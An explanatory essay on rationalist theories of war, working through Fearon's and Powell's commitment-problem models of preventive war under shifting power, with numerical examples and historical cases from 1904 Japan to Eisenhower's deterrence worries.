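# Preventive Motives and Commitment Problems Before a Permanent Shift in Power

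## Why costly fighting needs an explanation

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. They could have agreed beforehand to the same division that the war ends in, and kept the lives and property that the war destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated the central puzzle about war as why wars keep happening even though they are costly and leaders know it.

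The economic costs of war are large, even without counting the deaths. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on 60 countries over 150 years, finds that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10 percent and a rise in consumer prices of about 20 percent in the economy where the fighting takes place. Reuters, in *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026), reported a somewhat lower estimate from the International Monetary Fund, a fall in output of roughly 7 percent over five years, with damage that lasts for more than a decade.

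Costly wars are not puzzling if leaders are irrational, or if they collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thought that leaders' immunity from the costs mattered a great deal in practice, but he set it aside to ask whether rational leaders who count every cost to their country could still end up at war. If they could, wiser or more accountable leaders would not be enough to keep the peace.

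### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a province or its revenues. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, and the winner takes whatever is left. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A, so A will accept any share from 0.4 up. War is also worth 0.4 to B, so B will give A up to 0.6. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than fighting would. Political scientists call these settlements the bargaining range.

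The argument does not require even odds. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes p for A's chance of winning and d for the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These values add up to 1 − d, so peace always leaves an extra d for the two sides to share. In the example, d is 0.2, the distance from 0.4 to 0.6. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that even a side that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on its opponent. If A were certain to win, A would expect 0.8 from a war, and B might persuade A to leave B as much as 0.2.

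A grievance does not solve the puzzle either. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize and would rather fight than accept that. B holds the other 0.7 but expects only 0.4 from a war, so B does better to give A another 0.1, or somewhat more, than to fight. Slantchev shows that the two sides can never both prefer war to the existing division, because their expected payoffs from war add up to less than the whole prize. A grievance explains why one side demands a change, but not why the other would fight rather than concede.

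Fearon names three assumptions behind this result: both sides understand that there is a single true probability of victory, leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure half of the stakes, and the two sides can divide the stakes finely. Divisibility looks like the easiest to attack. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and a throne cannot be divided. Fearon answered that sides can usually add money or concessions on other matters to reach an acceptable split, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, or can leave the outcome to chance, as Mafia families have done with building contracts.

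Powell went further and argued that an indivisible prize is really a problem of keeping promises. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, with the odds set to match their odds in a war, and save what the war would have destroyed. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and an expected payoff of 0.4 from fighting, compared with nothing from accepting the result.

Another, less obvious assumption is that peace costs nothing. Powell and Slantchev both note that a state may have to keep up large forces year after year to deter an attack. If the cost of those forces exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat by war, the bargaining range may vanish. This is a separate route to war, and the argument about declining power does not depend on it.

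### Hidden information and promises that do not bind

Rational sides may fail to reach a deal even though a range of acceptable deals exists. Fearon found two explanations for this convincing: hidden information and the inability to commit.

Hidden information can prevent a settlement. If A and B each believe, from private information, that they have a 0.7 chance of winning, each demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The demands add up to 1.12, so no division can meet both. At least one side is wrong, and sharing their information would show which. But each side wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans, and the other side knows this and discounts what it hears.

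Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoiled the plan. Two sides can also agree about the odds but misjudge each other's willingness to fight. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's later warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

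A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has secrets. Both sides may see the bargaining range clearly and want a deal inside it, but the deal fails because both can foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. Slantchev stresses that nobody has to be lying, and the side making the promise may sincerely wish it could bind itself. The case for fighting before a loss of power rests on this kind of problem, and it holds only when the expected loss is large enough relative to the costs of war.

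The distinction between hidden information and commitment problems matters because better information can solve only the first. Powell gives two reasons for thinking that hidden information cannot fully explain war. First, of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time the fighters presumably knew a good deal about each other. Second, as the British government grew surer of what Hitler wanted before the war in 1939, it became more willing to fight. In the standard models of hidden information, learning the other side's true demands should have led to a settlement. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims lasted throughout the 1930s, and Powell does not deny that it shaped Britain's earlier concessions. He expects that both mechanisms often operate in the same war.

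### Who could enforce a deal

Two companies that distrust each other can sign a contract because a court will enforce it, backed by the police. States have a court but no police to enforce its judgments. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter (United Nations 2023), a state that wins a judgment at the International Court of Justice may turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply, and the Council may act "if it deems necessary". *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang 2025) reports that the Council has never done so. The likely vetoes of its five permanent members are a large part of the reason. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them.

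Even without an enforcer, states keep many of their promises, and Garay and her co-authors also find that compliance with the Court's judgments remains strong. States often keep their word because they will want something from the same partners later, and Slantchev accepts that this incentive can substitute for an enforcer. He thinks it is much weaker when one side could settle the matter permanently by force, since a partner that has lost everything has no cooperation left to withhold. Fearon cautions that states always lack an enforcer but only sometimes fight, so this lack cannot explain a war unless somebody can also identify the particular bargain that one side will want to break.

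An enforcer may be missing inside a state too. Dictators rarely rule alone, and they promise a share of power to the generals and party chiefs who support them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that no independent authority in a dictatorship can make the ruler keep those promises, because any judge or policeman answers to one of the parties. The allies' only real protection is the threat to replace the ruler, and they carry it out often. Svolik collected data on every dictator who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. These figures show that bargains at the top of such regimes break down in much the way that bargains between states do, though they do not show how many of the insiders acted because they feared losing their own power.

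### Preventive war, preemptive war and conquest

A preventive war is one that a side starts to forestall an expected loss of relative power, when the other side is not about to attack. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that Japan attacked partly because it feared what Russia could do in East Asia after finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway.

A side wages preemptive war, in the sense used here, when it believes that the other is about to attack and that striking first is an advantage. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack. Fearon pictures two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. This is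 also a commitment problem, but the gunslingers fear an immediate attack, whereas a side with a preventive motive fears what will happen years from now and may be safe today. In Levy's account, the side that preempts does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, while the side that acts preventively wants war now because it expects a worse war or a worse bargain later.

Conquest differs from both because the attacker wants the territory or wealth itself, and would want it even if the balance of power were not going to change. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 is a reasonable example. Fearon reads the American-led war to reverse it as partly preventive, because control of that much oil would have given Iraq leverage over American policy, even though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

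As the Kuwait case suggests, wars seldom fit a single label. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Levy is much more cautious and can think of no war for which fear of decline was a sufficient cause. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, a reason to fight now that comes from expecting to be weaker later. A state can have this motive and never act on it, as when Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century.

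### Leverage and the weight of the future

Leverage is what a side can obtain in bargaining because of what it could obtain by fighting. If A's chance of winning in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to 0.8, war becomes worth 0.64 to A and only 0.16 to B, so the bargaining range for A's share moves up to between 0.64 and 0.84. B could previously count on at least 0.4 but can now get at most 0.36, even though no fighting has occurred. A is the rising side and B the declining side because both expect leverage to shift toward A.

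How much B minds the shift depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. At 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 percent of the same benefit today, and one the year after for 81 percent. At 0.5, the figures are 50 and 25 percent. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, A and B always split the bargaining range down the middle, and the shift comes next year and lasts. B's share then falls from 0.5 to 0.26, a loss of 0.24 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are together equivalent to losing 2.16 today, more than twice what the whole prize yields in a year. With a factor of 0.5, they are equivalent to losing only 0.24. Levy suggests that elected leaders may be less patient than most, since they answer for a war fought now but can leave the harm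 from delay to their successors.

The extreme case is a loss of power that the losing side expects to be permanent. Some people expect AI to cause such losses, by giving one state lasting dominance over its rivals or by making a ruler impossible to remove at home. Levy quotes Bismarck as saying that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". This is a good objection when the losing side might recover, but it is weaker when that side will not. Does expecting a permanent loss of power give a side good reason to strike first, and do those who expect such a loss act on it?

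## Why promises fail when power is about to shift

In the earlier example of A and B, the prize yields 1 every year. The two sides are equally likely to win a war this year, but from next year onward A's chance of winning rises to 0.8. We now assume that a war destroys a fifth of the yield in every year that follows, and that the winner keeps the rest for good.

A and B would both rather split the prize evenly forever, for 0.50 a year each, than fight today for 0.40. But next year A could get 0.64 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.50. B foresees this, and this year is its last chance to fight on even terms.

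A could try to pay B in advance, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole year's yield, which is 1. From next year B has to leave A at least 0.64, so B can keep at most 0.36. With a discount factor of 0.95, this year makes up 5 percent of the value of the whole future, and the later years make up the other 95 percent. Expressed as a steady yearly amount, waiting is therefore worth at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.392 to B. Fighting is worth 0.40 a year, so B fights.

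With a discount factor of 0.90, waiting is worth up to 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.36 = 0.424, so B waits. Greater patience makes war more likely here, because one year's concession, however generous, matters little to a side that cares about all the years after it. Patience usually helps cooperation, because patient partners have more to lose from a quarrel.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell treats this as a kind of cash shortage. With a discount factor of 0.95, fighting is worth 8 to B over the whole future and waiting is worth 7.84. A would be willing to cover the difference, 0.16 of one year's yield, out of its later gains, but it has nothing more to give this year. If a lender or an ally advanced the money, B would have no reason to fight. A bad year makes the shortage worse. With a discount factor of 0.90, B normally waits, but if the prize yielded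 only 0.5 this year, fighting would be worth 3.8 and waiting 3.74, so B would fight.

### Fearon's condition

The figures above are based on B naming the terms every year, so they show the best B can hope for. In Fearon's model, A instead makes a demand in each period, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Fearon also counted B's damage from war as a single loss, cB, instead of a destroyed fraction of the prize. A's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 in every later period, and δ is the discount factor.

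The whole future flow is worth 1/(1 − δ). If B fights now, it expects

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.

After the shift, A will demand as much as it can without provoking B to fight. War would then give B a payoff of (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB, so A will leave B just enough to match that, which is 1 − p2 − cB(1 − δ) per period.

The best A can do for B today is to demand nothing. B then gets 1 now and the smaller amount afterwards, for a total of

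1 + δ[1 − p2 − cB(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

B attacks if fighting now is worth more than this. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and cancelling the common terms leaves Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly B's expected decline, and the right side is B's cost of war, scaled down because B bears it once while the decline lasts forever. The formula applies as long as B could still expect something from a war after the shift. In the example at 0.95, the left side is 0.76 − 0.50 = 0.26. If war took a fifth of B's expected winnings, B would lose 2, or two full years of the prize, but the right side would be only 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. The left side is still much larger, so B attacks.

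B attacks at 0.90 too, which it did not do when it could name the terms. Its cost of war is now 1, so the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01. Peace still saves a fifth of the prize, but A now takes all of that saving, which leaves B no better off after the shift than if it had fought a war it would probably lose. On these terms B would wait only if its discount factor were below about two-thirds. The danger of a shift therefore depends a great deal on how the two sides will share the gains from peace afterward.

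### Powell's general condition

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) noticed that scholars of coups, secessionist wars and legislatures were describing the same problem. In each case, the sides are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either side can use some form of power to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the share each can lock in changes over time.

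Powell's condition for war does not depend on who names the terms. Write MA(t) and MB(t) for what A and B can lock in by fighting at time t, and V for the value of the whole stream. A can promise B all of today's yield. From tomorrow A can always secure MA(t+1) by force, so B cannot believe any promise that would leave A with less. The most that A can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[V − MA(t+1)]. If B can lock in more than this today, it fights. Powell rearranges the comparison into

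δMA(t+1) − MA(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)].

Bargaining fails when the amount the rising side can secure grows in one period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting.

At a discount factor of 0.95, V is 20, each side can lock in 8 today, and A will be able to lock in 12.8 next year. The left side is 0.95 × 12.8 − 8 = 4.16, which exceeds the right side, 20 − 16 = 4, so they fight. At a discount factor of 0.90, the left side is 1.76 and the right side is 2, so a peaceful deal is possible.

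The test is simpler when the sides are very patient. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, fighting is certain when the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d. In the example that is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against 0.20. A rise of less than 25 percentage points would not meet the test, however patient the sides were. This threshold falls as war becomes less destructive, to just over 5 points if war destroys only a twentieth of the prize.

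Few things change a side's chance of winning a war by 25 percentage points in a year, and Powell admits that such large shifts may seem implausible, partly because a side that is falling behind can often spend more on arms. He thinks an ally changing sides might cause a shift that large. The strongest statistical support he could find came from American state legislatures, where Democrats were more likely to tie up state agencies in procedural rules when they expected to lose control. But a change in a few legislative seats can transfer nearly all the power at once, and he doubts that the finding applies where force decides who rules.

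### Fast and slow shifts

A slower shift gives A more time to compensate B. Suppose A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.65 next year and to 0.8 the year after. A can now give B the whole yield for two years, and is willing to because it expects to do so well afterwards. The table shows how this affects B's choice, again assuming B gets the best terms it could hope for.

| Discount factor | Fighting now, per year | Waiting, one-year rise | Waiting, two-year rise |
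|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.482 |
| 0.95 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.422 |
| 0.97 | 0.400 | 0.379 | 0.398 |

The extra year prevents the war if the discount factor is 0.95, but not if it is 0.97. B will wait if at least a sixteenth of the value of the whole future arrives before A's rise is complete, because A can fully compensate B only in those years. If the same rise took ten years at an even pace, B would fight only if the discount factor were above about 0.994.

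The two-year case at 0.97 also shows that Powell's condition, though sufficient for war, is not necessary for it. A's gains in the two years are about 3.5 and 3.4, well short of the 6.7 surplus from peace in each year, so the condition is never met. B fights anyway because it considers the whole decline, not only the next year's part of it.

Krainin (2015) derived a condition that takes account of this and found that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war. This matters for history because great powers usually overtake one another through decades of uneven growth. Krainin also found that the war may come only after some delay. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.8 in two years. B can take 0.6 of the prize this year, which leaves A no worse off than fighting at once, and attack next year while the odds are still even.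 This is worth 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.41 to B, slightly more than fighting today. A year of peace before an expected shift therefore doesn't show that the shift is harmless.

Slow shifts in power can also end peacefully. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note in *The Armed Peace* that when the sides can keep adjusting their bargain as power moves, the rising side can take what it wants in small steps, none large enough for the declining side to go to war over. The declining side may therefore lose as much in the end as it would in a fast shift, but without any fighting.

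### What the declining side fears

A side may fight a preventive war even if it does not expect its rival to attack later. In the example, A makes a larger demand after the shift, B gives way, and the two live in peace. Fearon writes that the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". Even in that peace, B loses the difference between the settlements it can get now and those it will get later.

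Reassurance about A's intentions does not solve the problem, because both sides in the model already know each other's aims and agree about the odds of winning a war, now and later. Fearon argued that in the Kuwait case, fewer competing oil sellers would have meant higher prices whatever Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, intended. Doubts about a rival's character can still make the problem worse.

B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year instead of accepting A's larger demand, A would gain nothing by making the demand, and B's leverage would not fall. B would then have no reason to fight today. But A knows that next year B will prefer a poor settlement to a war it will probably lose.

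The rising side, A, has good reason to want less power. War today would give A 0.40 a year. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and A could permanently limit its future chance of winning to 0.78 instead of 0.80. B could then keep 0.376 a year after the shift, which would make waiting worth 0.407 a year to B, so B would not attack. A would give up the first year's yield and collect 0.624 in every later year. This is equivalent to 0.593 a year from the start, almost 50% more than A would get from war.

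Fearon found something like this in classical European diplomacy. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Handing over territory works because it moves sources of strength to the other side. A promise to grow more slowly is much weaker, since A can break that promise once A is strong enough.

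### First strikes and strategic territory

Fearon treated preemptive war and disputes over strategic territory as separate commitment problems. Powell argues that both have the same mechanism as preventive war, because in each a side that chooses peace today gives power to its rival.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, except that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to either side, and no division of the prize can give both of them 0.52. Yet both would prefer an even split to the resulting war. If A holds back and B then strikes, A's chance of winning drops from 0.65 to 0.35. This 30-point shift is as large as the one in the running example, and it happens as soon as A decides to keep negotiating.

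The argument applies only when attacking improves the odds of winning. If new weapons only reduce the attacker's losses, Fearon shows, the range of workable deals narrows but no commitment problem of this kind arises. If they make total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may become less willing to fight. He also doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but even then he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war.

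Conceding strategic territory itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad in a European war. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests that both sides wanted to avoid that war and that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have helped to cause it.

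Fearon's later work, as Powell reports it, shows that conceding useful land does not always lead to war. If each small concession changes the odds only slightly, the stronger side takes a little at a time and the weaker side always gives way, so they never fight. War requires a jump in the odds, as when the land includes a mountain pass or a river line. In Fearon's version, even a small jump is enough if the sides are patient. Powell traced this to Fearon's treatment of the loss from war as one-off, which makes it negligible next to an endless future. If war instead destroys a lasting fraction of the prize, the jump has to be large, at least 25 percentage points when the fraction is a fifth. Powell thought jumps of that size less plausible, and most rivers and ridges probably do not produce them.

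### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model treats each side as a single decision-maker. Real governments contain factions, and Powell shows that if victory would help a ruling faction stay in office, the faction may choose a war that the country as a whole would rather avoid. The model can therefore fail to predict some wars.

It also assumes that both sides know exactly how the odds will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and keep revising those estimates. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than the older models predict, because a sudden advantage is less alarming when nobody can be sure how much it will grow or whether it will last. Statistical tests on power shifts and wars between states support the model.

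The amount of doubt needed to keep the peace again depends on who gains from peace. In the running example at 0.95, if B gets the best available terms, a 5 percent chance that A's rise will never come makes waiting worth about 0.403, so B waits. If A sets the terms, B waits only if it thinks the rise has at least a roughly 87 percent chance of failing. A 5 percent chance is enough in the first case partly because B was already close to indifferent.

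The assumption that the winner takes everything matters at least as much. Suppose the winner of a war gets three-quarters of what is left and the loser keeps the rest. Fighting today is still worth 0.40 to B. But after the shift, A could expect only 0.52 from a war instead of 0.64, so B could keep up to 0.48. Waiting would then be worth about 0.506 to B, and B would not fight however patient it was.

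Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 that ended without total military victory. They ask how a commitment problem could have caused such a war if both sides survived it. If the two rivals still have the same reasons to break a peace, the new peace should be as hard to keep as the one before the war.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles, with a chance to bargain before each one. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, and a side that attacks by surprise has the advantage in that battle. While resources are plentiful, a surprise attack can be so tempting that no settlement holds. Fighting reduces what a surprise attack could win, until the prospect of another long war is enough to deter both sides and they can make peace. By then, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the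 start. In this model, a large, rapid shift in power is not sufficient for war, because the sides may be able to deter each other from exploiting it. The model covers surprise attacks, not the slow growth of a rival, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect the lesson to carry over because the underlying mechanism is the same.

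## What changes when the loss is permanent

In the running example, B's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2 next year and never recovers. Most real losses of power are less final, because states rebuild their armies, find new allies and see their rivals weaken. Letting B recover after some time shows how much of the danger of war comes from the loss being permanent.

Suppose A gives B all of this year's yield to keep it from attacking, and in later years the two sides split the savings from peace evenly. B then gets 0.26 a year while it is weak and 0.50 a year once it recovers. Suppose also, for the moment, that A never attacks while it is ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, B will accept 15 years of weakness but would rather fight than accept 16.

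At that level of patience, then, even a temporary loss can cause war. About 64 percent of the harm from a permanent loss falls in its first 20 years, and later years add much less because they are discounted so heavily. The table shows what waiting is worth to B per year at other levels of patience.

| Discount factor | Fighting now | Waiting, loss lasts 20 years | Waiting, loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
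| 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.408 |
| 0.95 | 0.400 | 0.379 | 0.297 |
| 0.99 | 0.400 | 0.462 | 0.267 |

With a discount factor of 0.80, B waits whether the loss lasts 20 years or forever, and with 0.95 it fights in both cases. At 0.99, B waits out the 20-year loss but fights over the permanent one. A very patient side gives weight to the recovery that follows a temporary loss, but a permanent loss has no recovery, so more patience only makes waiting look worse. Permanence therefore matters most to people who value the distant future almost as much as the present, and hardly at all to a leader who thinks no further than the next election.

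### When the loser cannot retaliate

In a long relationship, patience usually helps both sides keep their promises. Suppose A and B each get 0.50 a year from a deal, and either could break it and take the whole yield of 1 for one year. The victim would then retaliate, leaving both with 0.40 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheating yields 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43 a year on average, after discounting. This is less than 0.50, so the deal holds. With a discount factor of 0.80, cheating yields 0.52, so the deal breaks down.

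This protection disappears if the cheater can eliminate the victim. Fearon points out that his two gunslingers cannot rely on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. Repetition therefore does not make the truce safe, however long the two expect to live side by side. In the earlier example, a surprise attack that wins outright with probability 0.65 and destroys a fifth of the prize is worth 0.52 in every future year, which is more than 0.50 at any discount factor.

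Few declining states face elimination. In the running example, B can still fight for 0.16 after the shift, and a real state like B could also withhold trade or join a coalition against A. But the threat of retaliation can stop working as a deterrent well before the loser is eliminated. Powell describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which two political parties take turns in office. Each year, a party gets 1 if only its own policies are in force, 0 if only its rival's are, and an amount in between, say 0.7, if both parties' are. If each party governs half the time, each averages 0.7 a year when both leave the other's policies in place, but only 0.5 when both always repeal them. A party that expects to govern nine years in ten, however, averages 0.9 under constant repeal, so its rival can't deter it by threatening to repeal its policies in return.

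When the weaker party takes office, it therefore has reason to protect its laws with procedures that make them hard to change, even if those procedures also make the laws less effective. If this reduces the value of its laws by a fifth, the party can still expect at least 0.56 a year with both sets of policies in force, compared with 0.1 if the stronger party keeps repealing its laws. The weaker party will still hold power occasionally, but too rarely to punish the stronger party.

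### When fighting later is not an option

A side that puts off a war can usually still fight it later. If the odds stay even, B can take 0.50 this year and fight next year. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 0.405 a year, slightly more than fighting today, so B has no reason to hurry. But once B's chance of winning has permanently fallen to 0.2, fighting is worth only 0.16 a year, so B cannot undo a mistaken decision to wait.

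The same weakness is why A would not believe a promise by B to fight later. The more complete B's loss, the less B could gain from that war.

B can foresee the shift and still wait to fight until the last year in which its odds are good, as in Krainin's delayed wars. But real governments don't know which year that is, and one that waits too long loses its chance. A government unsure of the date therefore has reason to act early, before it has learned all it could about whether it needed to.

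### Temporary advantages are dangerous too

So far A has never attacked while it was ahead. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8 this year and will fall back permanently to 0.5 next year. Fighting now is worth 0.64 a year to A. If A waits, B can give it the whole yield this year, but from next year B can always secure 0.40 a year by fighting, so A can keep at most 0.60. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth at most 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62 a year, so A fights now to lock in its advantage.

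A now has the preventive motive, even though it is the stronger side. Its incentive to fight is larger than B's was in the permanent case, where fighting was worth 0.40 and waiting at most 0.392. Both sides face a fall of 30 percentage points, but A already expects 0.64 from a war, so it gains less from a single year of having everything.

Before A gets ahead, B can no longer plan to wait out 15 years of weakness, because A may use that time to make its advantage permanent by force. If A's advantage will start next year and last only one year, B can wait and have the whole yield this year, but it then faces a war that is worth 0.16 a year to it. Waiting is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.202, far below the 0.40 that B expects from fighting today. B has more reason to attack in this case than when A's lead would be permanent, because a permanent lead gives A no deadline for attacking.

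A would let its advantage pass rather than fight to keep it if the discount factor were below 0.90, or if war destroyed 22 percent of the prize instead of 20. Permanence matters a great deal when the side that is ahead would not fight to keep its lead, but if it would, a brief advantage can be as dangerous as a lasting one.

Powell found this pattern inside states as well. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs, and a coup is worthwhile for a rich elite only during a severe downturn. The majority would promise years of low taxes to prevent the coup, but everyone knows it will raise them once the economy recovers, so the elite stages the coup during the downturn. In Fearon's model of secessionist wars, rebels face a government that is usually strong but briefly weak. The government can offer them control of their region now, but it cannot credibly promise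 to respect that control after it regains its strength.

Political scientists often call such periods windows. Stephen Van Evera distinguished windows of opportunity, when a side's advantage is fading, from windows of vulnerability, when a danger to it is growing. He argued that both open wider when attacking is easier than defending, because a modest change in the size of two armies then has more effect on who can conquer whom. Fearon knew of no other scholar who had examined at any length the role of the problem of credible promises in preventive war.

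Levy sums up the thinking behind preventive wars as "better now than later". The strength of that reasoning depends on what "later" would bring, and it can influence a government without being decisive. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Fearon thinks Russia might have liked to avoid an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. In Fearon's view, the prospect of a stronger Russia made them much more willing to risk war, but it is hard to argue that this prospect alone caused the war.

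### The case for waiting

A strike is irreversible too. It kills people and may turn a rival into a lasting enemy, even if the threat turns out to have been imaginary. A side that is unsure whether the shift is coming has to choose between striking and waiting, and it may never be able to undo either choice.

The following figures are illustrative. A government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a feared shift is real. If it is, and nobody stops it, the government will lose 100. A strike would bring a loss of 20 and have an 80 percent chance of preventing the shift. Striking now therefore means a certain loss of 20 plus a 6 percent chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 26.

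Now suppose the government can wait to find out whether the shift is real, and a later strike would still work half the time. In 70 percent of cases, the shift isn't real and the government loses nothing. In the other 30 percent, it loses 20 by striking and still has an even chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 70. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3 × 70 = 21, which is 5 less than from striking now. This difference is the option value of waiting. The government saves 14 on average by avoiding unnecessary strikes, but loses 9 because a late strike is less likely to work.

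If a later strike cannot work, waiting leads to a loss of 30, while striking now still leads to a loss of 26. Waiting becomes the worse choice because the government can no longer act on what it learns. Waiting remains the better choice as long as a later strike has more than a one-in-three chance of success.

For waiting to make sense, the government also has to learn something from it. Suppose the government may not learn the truth in time. If it doesn't, it will still be guessing, and its only military option will be the less effective strike. A blind strike would then mean a loss of 35 and doing nothing a loss of 30, so it would do nothing. Waiting is therefore better than striking now only if the chance of learning the truth is above about 44 percent. The case for waiting is weaker when the rival can hide what it is doing.

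These figures leave out the chance that the strike itself causes an irreversible disaster, such as a nuclear war. If the disaster would be as bad as the feared shift, a 4 percent chance of it adds 4 to the expected loss from striking now and removes the advantage over waiting, even when a later strike is impossible. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, a 0.4 percent chance is enough. A later strike would carry the same danger, but in this example the government would launch one only if the threat proved real.

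### Eisenhower and the cost of endless deterrence

In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about living with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In the passage Powell quotes, Eisenhower expected that the United States would always have to be ready to do more harm than it would suffer. He thought that if this continued indefinitely, the cost would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Americans would then have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

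Eisenhower's reasoning is hard to dismiss as reckless. He was thinking about future generations, and Powell notes that he apparently believed the United States could deter a Soviet attack. He worried about having to pay for deterrence forever.

Powell described a separate route to war that needs no shift in power, only expensive deterrence. Suppose two equally strong states each produce 0.50 a year and must each spend 0.12 of it on forces to deter the other, which leaves each with 0.38 in peacetime. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, but the winner would keep the remaining 0.80 a year and have nobody left to deter. With even odds, war is worth 0.40 a year to each state, so both prefer it to peace. If deterrence cost each of them only 0.08, peace would leave each with 0.42 and neither would fight. They would do better still if neither had any forces, but each would have to trust the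 other to stay disarmed. Any advantage from arming for an attack and striking first makes war more tempting.

These figures assume very patient states, which care about the expense over the whole future and not about the year in which they fight. As with a permanent loss of power, patience makes war more attractive, because peace requires paying every year, while a victory would end the expense permanently.

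Reducing the cost of deterrence is one way out, and Eisenhower looked for ways to do it. About two weeks after the letter, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 163d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he told his advisers that their methods of defending the American way of life might endanger it. He feared that the country would become a "garrison state", but he also asked for a defence programme it could sustain for a long time, built around a minimum force that could expand quickly. In another discussion in the State Department records, he said that Americans would do whatever they were told was necessary for a certain time, but that doing it indefinitely would require compulsory controls.

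Eisenhower's administration came to rely more heavily on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large armies, and historians generally agree that he rejected preventive war. The following year NSC 5440, a policy paper in the State Department records, concluded that the United States and its allies could maintain a major deterrent if they had the will. In his 1958 *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, Eisenhower still counted the cost of security among the world's greatest difficulties, because voters might refuse to keep paying it or the government might impose dangerous controls to make them pay.

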